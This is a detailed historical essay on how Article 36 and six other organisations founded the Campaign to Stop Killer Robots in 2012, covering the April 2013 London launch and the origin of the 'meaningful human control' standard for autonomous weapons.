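# Article 36 and the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

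## How seven organisations formed the campaign in 2012

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty against weapons able to choose and attack targets by themselves. Representatives of seven organisations founded it in New York on 19 October 2012. One of the seven was Article 36, a small British NGO that works on the harm weapons do. Article 36's founders had come from the campaign against cluster bombs, as had many others at the New York meeting.

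### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensor data without further human action. The armed drones that flew over Afghanistan and Yemen were not autonomous in this sense, because a person made the final decision to fire. The Israeli Harpy comes closer. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) describes how it loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives onto the radar if it is not a friendly one. The Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

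Campaigners in 2012 spoke mostly of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning future weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Because these weapons did not yet exist, campaigners could ask for a pre-emptive ban, one that states agree before a weapon is in use. The wider term "autonomous weapons systems" has since caught on. Human Rights Watch, which came to coordinate the campaign, acknowledges in its overview *Killer Robots* that some of these systems have existed for years, though within narrow limits.

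International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. It also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break the law "in some or all circumstances". The British NGO Article 36 took its name from this provision. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pointed to a weakness in the provision. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) observed that each state reviews its own weapons in good faith and need not disclose the outcome.

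The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers, and Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) cites it as the precedent for a protocol on autonomous weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a proposal.

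### From cluster bombs to Article 36

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode go on killing people after the fighting ends. A 2008 treaty banned them, and the Cluster Munition Coalition led the NGO campaign for the ban. Thomas Nash coordinated the coalition from 2004 to 2011. Richard Moyes co-chaired it while working as policy director of the British NGO Landmine Action, later Action on Armed Violence. He told a UK parliamentary committee that his background was in landmine clearance and bomb disposal. Laura Boillot managed the coalition's campaigning from 2007 and became its director in 2011, before joining Article 36.

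Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action at first opposed a ban on cluster munitions and asked for a moratorium instead. In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) draw on John Borrie's account of how this changed. Borrie, who worked in the Red Cross's arms unit at the time, credits Moyes, Nash and a third campaigner with shaping the strategy in 2004 and 2005 and persuading others to treat cluster bombs as they had treated landmines. The people they persuaded included Steve Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch. So Moyes and Nash, the founders of Article 36, had already once helped persuade Human Rights Watch to support a ban.

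They set up Article 36 in 2011, after the cluster munitions treaty had come into force. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that they saw no existing organisation that would leave them free to work on whatever weapons issue needed attention. Moyes had particular reason to feel this, because in March 2008, while still at Landmine Action, he had expressed an interest in campaigning against autonomous weapons and found little support among his colleagues.

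### ICRAC and the academics

The people who kept raising the subject in those years were mostly academics. In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at a meeting in Sheffield. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that they had read one another's papers and found they were all worried that autonomous weapons appeared in the plans of every branch of the US forces while states were not discussing them at all.

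The wording of ICRAC's early proposals matters to a later dispute. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on the international community to begin a discussion about arms control, and proposed that the discussion "consider" a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, among other measures. The closing statement of ICRAC's Berlin workshop the following year went further, saying that an arms control regime "should prohibit" the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of such weapons. A majority of participants voted for the text and 21 people signed it. Others disagreed about the ethics, the political strategy and the drafting.

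ICRAC also had a technical argument. In Sharkey's 2012 version, robots lack three things they need to tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors can perhaps detect a human being but can tell little else about the person. Programmers have no definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into code, since the 1977 protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. And machines have no common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. On proportionality, Sharkey separated an easy problem from a hard one. Software can already help choose the bomb that will do the least damage around a target, but Sharkey thought only an accountable commander could judge whether to attack at all, given what the attack is worth.

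### The call of March 2012, and who was first

Article 36 published its own call, *Ban autonomous armed robots*, on 5 March 2012. It was written by Nash, Moyes and Matthew Bolton, an academic who had written with Nash about the cluster munitions treaty. They began with landmines, which respond with force to a signal, the pressure of a foot. They argued that a fully autonomous robot does the same when the signal is a shape on an infrared sensor, and that both are "killing by machine", however complicated the machinery between the signal and the force.

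Better sensors would partly answer Sharkey's objection, but not the objection that machines should not make decisions to kill. Bolton and colleagues accepted an awkward consequence of the landmine comparison, which is that the line has to apply to simple devices too, including anti-vehicle mines, which were still legal. They allowed that missile defence might need separate consideration. The statement lacked detail as a policy proposal. Its title calls for a ban, but the text proposes "a red line" at fully autonomous targeting and names neither a treaty nor a forum.

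Article 36 has repeatedly described itself as the first NGO to call for a ban, including in *Killer robots debate gets serious*, its account of the events of 2012, and in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), published on the day of the London launch. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007, provides some outside support. She wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012 that Article 36 was the first NGO to suggest an outright ban, although she dated the suggestion to April. She mentioned the Berlin statement in the same paragraph, but called ICRAC "an association of scientists and philosophers" and so did not count it as an NGO.

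Others do count ICRAC as a non-governmental organisation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* describes it as one that experts established in 2009, and Sharkey, speaking for ICRAC at the UN in 2018, called it "an academic NGO". If they are right, Article 36's claim is doubtful. The 2009 mission statement only asked states to consider a prohibition, but the Berlin text of 2010 plainly demanded one. The best objection to relying on the Berlin text is that a workshop adopted it, not ICRAC as a body. Article 36 itself does not argue that ICRAC stopped short of demanding a prohibition. In the same sentence as its claim, it credits ICRAC's founders with having come together "to push for a prohibition".

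Article 36 was the first of the established weapons-campaigning NGOs to call publicly for a ban. Moyes had approached ICRAC's founders early in their work, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) states that the organisation's staff "are part of" ICRAC, so the two groups were not rivals.

### The New York meeting

Human Rights Watch was also taking up the issue at this time, but slowly. Mary Wareham of its arms division told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011, which then circulated in the office for about a year "with no particular urgency". Altmann and colleagues report, however, that Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how its concerns related to humanitarian law, and the two began to work together.

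The founding meeting followed on 19 October, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). The campaign's first-year history names the seven founders: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give the date as 17 November and a partly different list of founders, without ICRAC. Their date is almost certainly a mistake, because the launch statement and the recollections of ICRAC's founders, both from within a year of the meeting, put it in October.

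Wareham remembered the day's business as simple. The NGOs present agreed on the goal, made themselves the steering committee (the group that leads the campaign and takes its decisions) and planned to invite others to endorse it. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and a Japanese aid group, the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, soon joined the committee, bringing it to nine organisations.

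Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, Wareham. Neither the launch statement nor the first-year history gives a reason, but her experience and her employer's position probably explain the choice. Wareham had helped to coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s and had since worked on cluster munitions and small arms. Human Rights Watch was the best known of the seven organisations and had a long report nearly ready. It had also led the effort that produced the ban on blinding lasers, the one recent case of states prohibiting a weapon in advance.

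Most of the others had similar experience. IKV Pax Christi and Mines Action Canada, a coalition of more than 35 Canadian organisations, were both founding members of the Cluster Munition Coalition. Nash had worked at Mines Action Canada while coordinating the cluster munitions campaign, and IKV Pax Christi had published a report on drones and robots in warfare in May 2011. Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine ban, and had called for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons" in a journal article in April 2011. Of the two later arrivals, the Japanese association had helped to persuade its government to join the landmine treaty, and the Women's International League was the oldest women's peace organisation in the world. Pugwash had worked mainly on weapons of mass destruction.

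The other organisations needed ICRAC because none of them could speak with its authority about what robots can and cannot do. Article 36 had two people who had run a successful treaty campaign, and it had taken a public position on autonomous weapons seven months earlier. It lacked ICRAC's technical standing and the resources of Human Rights Watch.

### "Losing Humanity" and the Pentagon

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, the first detailed report on the subject by an NGO. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its central argument was that they would be unable to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality in the laws of war, especially in modern wars where fighters wear no uniform and soldiers must identify them by their conduct.

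A good part of this came from ICRAC. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division calling Sharkey's work "hugely influential" in the report. Sheffield compiled that document to show the impact of its own research, so it had good reason to include praise, but it also lists 17 pages of the report that cite Sharkey.

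Article 36 welcomed the report but had a reservation about this line of argument. It suggested that it might be "unwise" to tie opposition too tightly to assertions about what robots will or will not be able to do. A case for a ban that rests on the failings of machines weakens as the machines improve. Article 36 also wanted the moral question of machines deciding to use force considered alongside the legal one.

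The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons two days after the report, according to the campaign, or three days after, according to ICRAC's founders. It was the first public policy on the subject by any country. As O'Connell records in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the directive counted a weapon as autonomous if it could choose and attack targets by itself after someone had switched it on. Readers disagreed about what it permitted. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, interpreted it as a general prohibition on use for five to ten years, with loopholes. Article 36 stressed that the directive called only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and did not rule the weapons out, and saw the existence of such a policy as a sign of where the US military was heading.

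### Why 2012?

ICRAC had been asking for action for three years with little result. Carpenter attributes this to a few central organisations that act as gatekeepers for such causes, an argument she develops in her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). For weapons, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and other groups join a campaign once one of them has taken up the issue. Carpenter applied this to killer robots in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, writing that the advocacy community had "virtually ignored" ICRAC until Human Rights Watch published its report, and that within a month nine organisations had joined a steering committee.

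That order of events is wrong. Seven of the nine organisations had agreed to form the committee a month before the report came out, so the report cannot have drawn the founders in. The theory can still hold, because it depends on Human Rights Watch's decision to adopt the issue, which came before publication.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue instead that professional campaigners who move between NGOs matter more than gatekeepers, and that new campaigns begin when these people have finished the last one. In their view, large organisations then hurry to join to avoid losing control of how the issue is presented. Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch "soon thereafter" began work on its report. The careers of Nash, Moyes and Boillot fit this account very well, but the chronology fits it less well, because Human Rights Watch had included the subject in a planning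 memo in 2011 and had approached ICRAC the month before Article 36 published anything. The March statement may have sped up Human Rights Watch's work, but it did not prompt it.

They also hold that the campaigners chose a ban because it suited their skills, whereas ICRAC would have preferred regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the Berlin statement, at least for fully autonomous weapons. ICRAC also wanted restrictions on remotely controlled armed robots, and the coalition left out that part of ICRAC's programme.

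Two other international weapons campaigns were already under way in 2012, one on nuclear weapons and one on explosive weapons in towns and cities, and Article 36 was active in both. Boillot told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen in 2017 that running three campaigns at once had made money and attention scarce.

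## What Article 36 did at the London launch of April 2013

The campaign was six months old when it went public in London. On Monday 22 April 2013 it held a conference for NGOs. On Tuesday 23 April it gave a press conference, staged a stunt outside Parliament, sent a letter to the prime minister and briefed parliamentarians. Article 36 sent Nash, Moyes and Boillot to the launch.

### The conference of 22 April

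The NGOs met at the Human Rights Action Centre, in Amnesty International UK's building. Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) records 65 people from 30 groups, most of them British. Only 13 of the groups had joined the campaign by then. The campaign's launch statement gives 60 people from 33 NGOs, but Wareham's figures come with a list of names and are probably more reliable.

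Boillot opened and chaired the first plenary. Sharkey said that years of trying to interest the public had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". Goose argued for a pre-emptive ban and predicted that the moral objection, which he called the "ugh" factor, would prevail. *Losing Humanity* had relied mainly on the laws of war, so Goose's emphasis on morality brought him closer to Article 36's view of the best argument. He also said that a human must always be "meaningfully involved in or in control of" decisions to fire.

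The rest of the day was spent in eight workshops. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch each had staff helping to run five of them. When the groups reported back, Article 36 gave four of the eight reports. Moyes spoke for the workshops on technical questions and research, and Nash for those on opposition to the ban and international outreach. Human Rights Watch gave two reports, and ICRAC and Mines Action Canada gave one each. Participants had agreed not to attribute remarks to individuals, so Moyes and Nash were reporting their groups' discussions, not necessarily Article 36's position.

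### Where to draw the line

Moyes ran the technical workshop with Sharkey. The group pictured a spectrum along which human control becomes less meaningful as a weapon becomes more autonomous. They readily accepted the principle that people should control attacks but had trouble applying it to particular cases. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on is part of the process but adds little to it. Some ship defences shoot down incoming missiles with very little human involvement, yet the group thought these useful and acceptable.

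The button-presser example shows that having a person in the process is not enough. The ship defences suggest that a high degree of autonomy is not always objectionable, perhaps because their targets are missiles rather than people. Moyes's group asked whether attacking an unmanned system differs from attacking people, but did not answer the question. Peter Asaro of ICRAC, reporting for the workshop on ethics, called defences against missiles "very challenging" and thought treaty negotiators might have to deal with them. Moyes's group was also unsure whether to think of a single robot or of a network in which sensors, computers and weapons are in different places.

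The group also had a political worry, that wherever the campaign drew its line, people might think it approved of whatever fell on the other side. The following month, OxPol, a politics blog at Oxford, published a sharper version of this objection, arguing that governments that wanted armed drones could show good intentions by supporting a ban on weapons nobody had, while still buying the drones. A partial answer from Asaro's workshop was that opposing autonomous weapons does not stop anyone from opposing drones on other grounds. That is true, but it does not address OxPol's point about how governments would use the campaign.

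### The case against a ban

Nash and Goose led the workshop on opposition. The group expected resistance from parts of the armed forces, arms manufacturers, some roboticists, academics and lawyers who wrote blogs, and rich states that wanted to keep their technological lead. Combat soldiers seemed less keen on the weapons than military researchers and, to the group's surprise, military lawyers. Nash admitted the group did not always have a "slam-dunk" answer to the arguments it had collected.

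The hardest objection was that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than soldiers do, in which case states might have a moral obligation to use them. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) summarises the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that robots do not feel the fear or anger that clouds a soldier's judgement. In 2009, Arkin agreed with Sharkey that such robots were not yet ready for the battlefield.

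Wareham records several replies from the workshops. Nash's group asked whether there was a more fundamental moral boundary against letting machines decide to kill, and doubted that programmers could reduce legal judgements to code. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, reporting on the legal workshop, appealed to precaution and asked whether anyone wanted to wait and find out. Asaro's group thought well-behaved weapons were unlikely and dangerous ones were likely to spread, but it preferred to argue from rights, saying that no machine should decide whether to take away a person's right to life.

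If someone built a machine that did spare more civilians, only the moral argument would still hold, and people who defend that argument would have to forgo a weapon that saved lives. Nobody who reported back said whether the campaign would accept this.

Article 36 expected Americans in particular to be persuaded by the argument that the weapons would keep soldiers safe. It responded by asking whether soldiers or civilians should bear the risks of war, and whether removing the risk to soldiers required full autonomy. The second question is the stronger reply, since remotely controlled drones already keep their operators out of danger.

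Another argument was that other countries would build the weapons anyway. The group had a good answer for Britain: a government that says it has no plans for such weapons has every reason to bind others as early as possible. That answer does nothing to persuade a government that does have plans. In the closing session, Brian Wood of Amnesty International said he wanted the campaign to convince the states doing the research, including the United States, Russia and China, that a ban was the safest way to protect themselves, because others could easily hack or steal the technology.

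The group had less to say about verification. Nash said only that there would be ways to check and that other treaties offered models. Critics would say that a military could add the decisive software at the last minute, and that inspectors could not tell an almost autonomous weapon from a fully autonomous one.

When asked where to draw the line, the group called for "meaningful, accountable human control" over every individual attack and wanted governments to bear the burden of proof. But Moyes's workshop on research listed the meaning of adequate or meaningful control among the topics that needed more work. Article 36 published its own paper using the phrase the next day.

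### What the coalition left open

The campaign was about to demand a ban on weapons it had not yet defined. Docherty's group was content with this for the time being, because negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. Participants in the workshop on national campaigning were less comfortable and asked for more information on "exactly what we are calling for".

It was also unclear whether the ban would apply to the police. The legal workshop wanted it to, partly so that a state could not escape the rules by denying that it was in an armed conflict. Nash's outreach workshop suggested a ban "under any circumstances", and Wood also wanted one that applied beyond war. The launch statement the next day still referred to decisions "on the battlefield", but Fortune (2013), in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, mentioned use in law enforcement as a possible danger to human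 rights.

Asaro thought that a robot which arrested people or fired tear gas at them without human control would violate their rights too, but the launch statement was about "lethal robot weapons", and in it Nash spoke of "lethal autonomous robots". According to Human Rights Watch (2013), the new Pentagon directive generally allowed fully autonomous systems only if they used nonlethal force, so a ban on lethal weapons alone would have left that exception in place. Article 36 later objected to the word "lethal", arguing in a paper on British policy that lethal force is a possible outcome of using any weapon and not a characteristic of some of them (Article 36, 2023).

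Drones were a delicate subject because several people in the room already campaigned against them, including the coordinator of Drone Wars UK and Medea Benjamin, a co-founder of the American peace group CODEPINK. Wareham told the conference that the campaign would not extend its demand to armed drones. She said it would word its statements carefully, and she invited anyone who disliked one to write in and suggest a better one.

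Nash's outreach group declined to choose a forum for negotiations until the campaign had studied where governments stood. In the meantime it proposed smaller steps, such as national moratoriums, declarations against investment and perhaps a ban passed by the Belgian parliament. Wood favoured a special conference called by the UN General Assembly and thought that talks outside the UN would be very difficult, given which states were developing the weapons. Goose had pointed to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. States chose the forum themselves on 15 November 2013, when they agreed to discuss the weapons at the CCW. Mines Action Canada reported that the campaign, which supported action "in any forum", welcomed the decision.

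### The launch of 23 April

The press conference took place at the Frontline Club in Paddington. Article 36's *Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Launch in London* (2013), the advance notice to journalists, lists Nash as chair and Williams, Sharkey and Goose as speakers. The campaign had assigned Sharkey to explain the technology, Goose to cover the case for a ban and American policy, and Nash and Moyes to explain what campaigners expected of Britain. The publications followed the same division of subjects. Human Rights Watch had released a review of the Pentagon directive the week before, and Article 36 issued its paper on British policy that day.

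At lunchtime a talking robot named David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The stunt ended with the delivery of a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron. The letter was on Article 36's letterhead and carried the names of eleven organisations, including the Methodist Church, the Quakers and the legal charity Reprieve (Article 36, 2013). They asked the government to clarify its position, to release information on any development of fully autonomous weapons in the UK, and to work for a treaty banning them.

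A Ministry of Defence spokesperson told journalists that there were no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems. The reply, reproduced in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, mentioned the Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles while a human operator "oversees the entire engagement". Participants in Moyes's workshop had found this kind of ship defence acceptable the day before. The ministry chose its example shrewdly, because overseeing an engagement may involve much less than deciding on each shot.

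In the afternoon the campaigners briefed the All Party Parliamentary Group on Weapons and Protection of Civilians at a meeting chaired by the Labour MP Martin Caton. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) reports that two members of the House of Lords attended, along with MPs and staff. Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted to make it illegal worldwide. Lord Harris stressed the difference between drones and fully autonomous weapons and said that "the human element is key".

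The campaign described them as new allies, but at least one of them, Harris, had asked about government policy on autonomous weapons four weeks earlier, as shown in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2013), a transcript of Lords proceedings. According to Article 36's *APPG on weapons and protection of civilians held annual meeting* (2013), the group that hosted the briefing had made support for a pre-emptive prohibition one of its priorities in January, and Article 36 was helping it on an informal and voluntary basis. By 2015 that help had become secretariat support, as Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems* (2015) records.

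This connection probably explains how a new campaign got a hearing in Parliament on its first day. On 17 June one of the group's vice-chairs, Nia Griffith, followed up by opening a Commons debate on whether the government would join international talks to limit the weapons (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

### Who organised the launch?

On the day, Article 36 said it was "hosting the launch", and it later went further, writing that it "organized the launch events in London on 22-23 April 2013". In his closing remarks to the NGO conference, however, Goose said that Boillot, along with Kate Castenson and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had mainly organised it. He also appears to have credited Wareham with the idea.

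Goose was thanking people for the conference on 22 April, while Article 36 claimed credit for both days, so the two accounts conflict only over the conference. Article 36's invitation, *NGO Conference on Killer Robots, London, 22 April 2013*, partly supports the group's claim. It names Article 36 as the organiser but all nine members of the leadership as hosts, and it directs questions about the event to Boillot and applications to join the campaign to Wareham. Both sides had an interest in the credit, since Goose and Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch and Article 36 wrote the invitation. Boillot most likely handled much of the practical work in London and shared the organising with Castenson and Wareham.

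Article 36 said it organised the events of 23 April, and nobody else claimed to have done so. The circumstances are consistent with its claim. Boillot dealt with the British press, the letter went out on Article 36's stationery, and the parliamentary hosts were a group it already assisted. Castenson dealt with the international press. However, Article 36 is the only source for the claim that it organised the whole day. The campaign's own report of the launch credits it only with the paper on British policy.

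Two news reports could have misled readers about whose campaign it was. AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013) presented the coalition as the creation of Human Rights Watch, while IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* said that Article 36 had launched "its" campaign. AFP's quotations from Goose match the Human Rights Watch press release, and IBTimes UK's quotations from Nash and Moyes match Article 36's, so each outlet seems to have credited the organisation whose press release it used.

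## The April 2013 paper on meaningful human control

*Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36's paper for the campaign's launch, was about a single government, but it contained a standard, "meaningful human control", that diplomats were soon debating in Geneva. Article 36's website dates the paper 19 April 2013, while its press release of 23 April describes the paper as published that day. Either way, Article 36 had almost certainly finished writing it before the workshops met on 22 April, so the phrase did not originate there.

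### The promise and the doctrine note

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise and compared it with a doctrine note that Astor's ministry had issued in 2011. The note described an imagined unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would take "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its sensors alone. It said this would be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system assessed the principles of humanitarian law properly and kept to the rules of engagement.

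The two statements are technically compatible, since Astor could promise that Britain would refrain from something the ministry considered lawful. But ministers had not explained what they meant by human control. If ordering a weapon into the air is enough, then the aircraft in the doctrine note is also under human control, and the promise excludes almost nothing. Article 36 said on the day of the launch that it would not accept such an open definition. Astor had also written that no planned "offensive" system would attack without a human in the "command decision-making process". That leaves out defensive systems, and the human could be merely the person who sends the weapon out.

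The ministry conceded that distinction and proportionality would be "difficult for a machine to solve", but expected artificial intelligence to be capable of it in less than 15 years. Article 36 objected to the idea that such rules have solutions. It argued that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, so a commander has to make a moral judgement. It added that the law gets its force from people who choose to obey it when they could do otherwise, and that hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the law.

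This argument does not depend on how well machines perform, which is consistent with Article 36's earlier warning against relying on their failings. The ministry could still have replied that the commander who launches the aircraft has already made the moral choice. Whether that is true depends on how much the commander knew and decided at the time, and Article 36 tried to define in its standard how much is enough.

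### Information, action and accountability

Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and allowed that there might be more. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and later effects, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

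An individual attack may include several target objects, so Article 36 was not asking for a separate decision about every shot. But it argued that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Without this limit, a commander could gather information on Monday, activate the weapon and leave it to carry out attacks for the rest of the week.

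The paper's examples include sensor-fuzed munitions, such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memorandum for diplomats, explains how these weapons work. A commander chooses a target area shortly before firing. The weapon's sensors then search the area for an object that fits certain parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match without further input from the commander.

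Firing the shell is a positive action, and the officer who ordered it can answer for the result. On a strict reading, however, the shell fails the 2013 information requirement. The commander can know what is in a small area a few minutes beforehand and what heat signature the sensors are set to detect, but cannot know why the weapon selected one vehicle and not another, because it selects its target after launch. A tractor or a school bus might also fit the signature.

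Article 36 probably intended a looser reading, because it suggested in the memorandum that a small, fixed area and a short time should let a commander judge the risk to civilians. On that reading, the shell meets the requirement where the only vehicles are military ones, but not beside a busy road.

Suppose the same sensors were on an aircraft that circled over a whole province for a day. A person would still have launched it and could still answer for it. But by the afternoon the commander would no longer know who was on the roads, and the aircraft might attack in a dozen unrelated places. The requirements of action and accountability rule this out only because of the words "individual attacks".

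Article 36 did not say whether its two examples, the shell and the anti-missile guns on ships, met the standard. It complained that the ministry had given no guidance on what made such weapons acceptable, and it warned of a "slippery slope" towards less control.

### Why have a treaty if the law is enough?

In March 2013 Martin Caton, the MP who later chaired the campaigners' briefing in Parliament, asked the Foreign Office whether it would call for an international ban. The minister Alistair Burt replied that existing humanitarian law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons". He said the government had no plans to call for a ban but remained committed to "effective control".

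Britain says it will not develop or deploy fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 responded that Britain should support a treaty prohibiting them whether or not it believes existing law already does. If it believes the law already rules them out, it should say so and support a treaty that makes the prohibition explicit. If it does not, then the law fails to protect something Britain says it will always protect, which is a further reason for a new rule.

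A treaty could still be useful even if the law already prohibited the weapons, because the doctrine note shows that a defence ministry can study the same law and conclude that such attacks would be legal. Article 36 also expected a treaty to stigmatise the weapons, making even states that did not join less likely to build them.

The second half is weaker. Burt's word "regulate" suggests that the government thought the law would permit some uses and forbid others, and anyone content with that result would see no gap to fill. Article 36's argument depends on British ministers' promise to keep human control, so it has no force against a state that has made no such promise. It also treats the British promise as permanent. Astor did say "always", but this was a political commitment that a later government could drop, and ministers had said more cautiously that they had "currently no intention"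 of developing the weapons.

Moyes said of the commitment he wanted, "It doesn't seem a lot to ask." But it would have required the ministry to give up an option that its own doctrine described as close to technically feasible.

The government did not change its position. At the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, it repeated that existing rules were sufficient and opposed a ban. Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013) called Britain isolated, though Article 36 was not a neutral observer. By 2016 Britain had said that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons systems, but it still opposed new law. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* objected that the government's idea of these systems was so narrow and futuristic that the pledge might allow weapons without enough human control.

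### A duty to keep control and a ban on weapons

The campaign's launch statement asked for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which would require negotiators to define that class of weapon. Article 36 wanted a positive obligation, a legal duty to keep every attack under meaningful human control. Negotiators would have to describe what people must know and do to meet this duty, which would apply whatever weapon they used.

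Article 36 presented the ban as part of "a broader argument" for a duty to keep each attack under human control. A prohibition follows from that duty because nobody could fulfil it while using a weapon that makes such control impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum for the April 2016 CCW meeting, starts from the ban instead and argues that only a prohibition can guarantee control. When it announced the memorandum, Human Rights Watch added that a requirement of control would "in effect prohibit" the weapons.

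The two proposals overlap only partly. A ban on development and production can stop a weapon before anyone uses it, while a duty over attacks applies only once there is an attack. But the duty covers cases that the ban misses, such as the operator in Moyes's workshop example who fires whenever a light comes on. That weapon is not fully autonomous in the campaign's sense, because a person has intervened. A treaty containing both would cover more than either alone, and the campaign later asked for both.

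Article 36 had been moving towards a broader proposal before the launch. *Killer robots debate gets serious* is undated, but it discusses reactions to the Pentagon directive of November 2012 and does not mention the London launch, so it probably dates from between December 2012 and the early months of 2013. In it, Article 36 made four recommendations:

- Campaigners should keep the debate broad, because force that does not kill also matters and simple systems may be as troubling as sophisticated ones.
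- They should make moral arguments as well as legal ones.
- While calling for a ban, they should make clear that remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons raise related problems.
- States need better ways to examine military technology before deploying it, since autonomy can arise from several systems working together.

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the article. Still, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would do little about simple systems or networks of separate sensors and weapons, whereas a duty that applied to every attack would cover both.

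Article 36 returned to the fourth recommendation in 2017, when some states were arguing that national weapon reviews under the treaty's article 36, the provision the NGO is named after, would be enough. The NGO's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) argues that reviews are insufficient by themselves, because reviewers can only test a weapon against existing rules and so need a rule about control. It suggests questions for reviewers, such as what objects or people other than the intended targets might match a target profile, and whether a commander can switch the system off.

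### Who came up with it?

In 2016 Article 36 wrote that it had coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had already credited it with the shorter phrase "meaningful human control" in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), citing the April 2013 paper as evidence. UNIDIR also thanked Moyes for taking part in a meeting on the subject, so its judgement was not wholly independent of Article 36. Righetti (2018) later credited Article 36 with the shorter phrase too, in an article on robotics.

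Many people had already spoken of "human control", including Lord Astor and the Pentagon officials who wrote the directive. The most important precursor is the Berlin Statement of 2010, whose signatories warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force. As ICRAC records, they also wanted at least one human being to be "personally responsible and legally accountable" for every decision to use force and for its foreseeable consequences. This demand is very close to Article 36's accountability requirement and predates it by two and a half years. The signatories also foresaw exceptions where automation had "long been customary", which might have covered the anti-missile guns.

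In May 2014, Sharkey used Article 36's phrase to describe ICRAC's own record. He said in Scoop's *Time for international action on killer robots* that ICRAC had been urging governments "for years" never to let machines select targets and use force without meaningful human control. This fairly describes what ICRAC wanted, but neither its 2009 mission statement nor the Berlin text contains the phrase.

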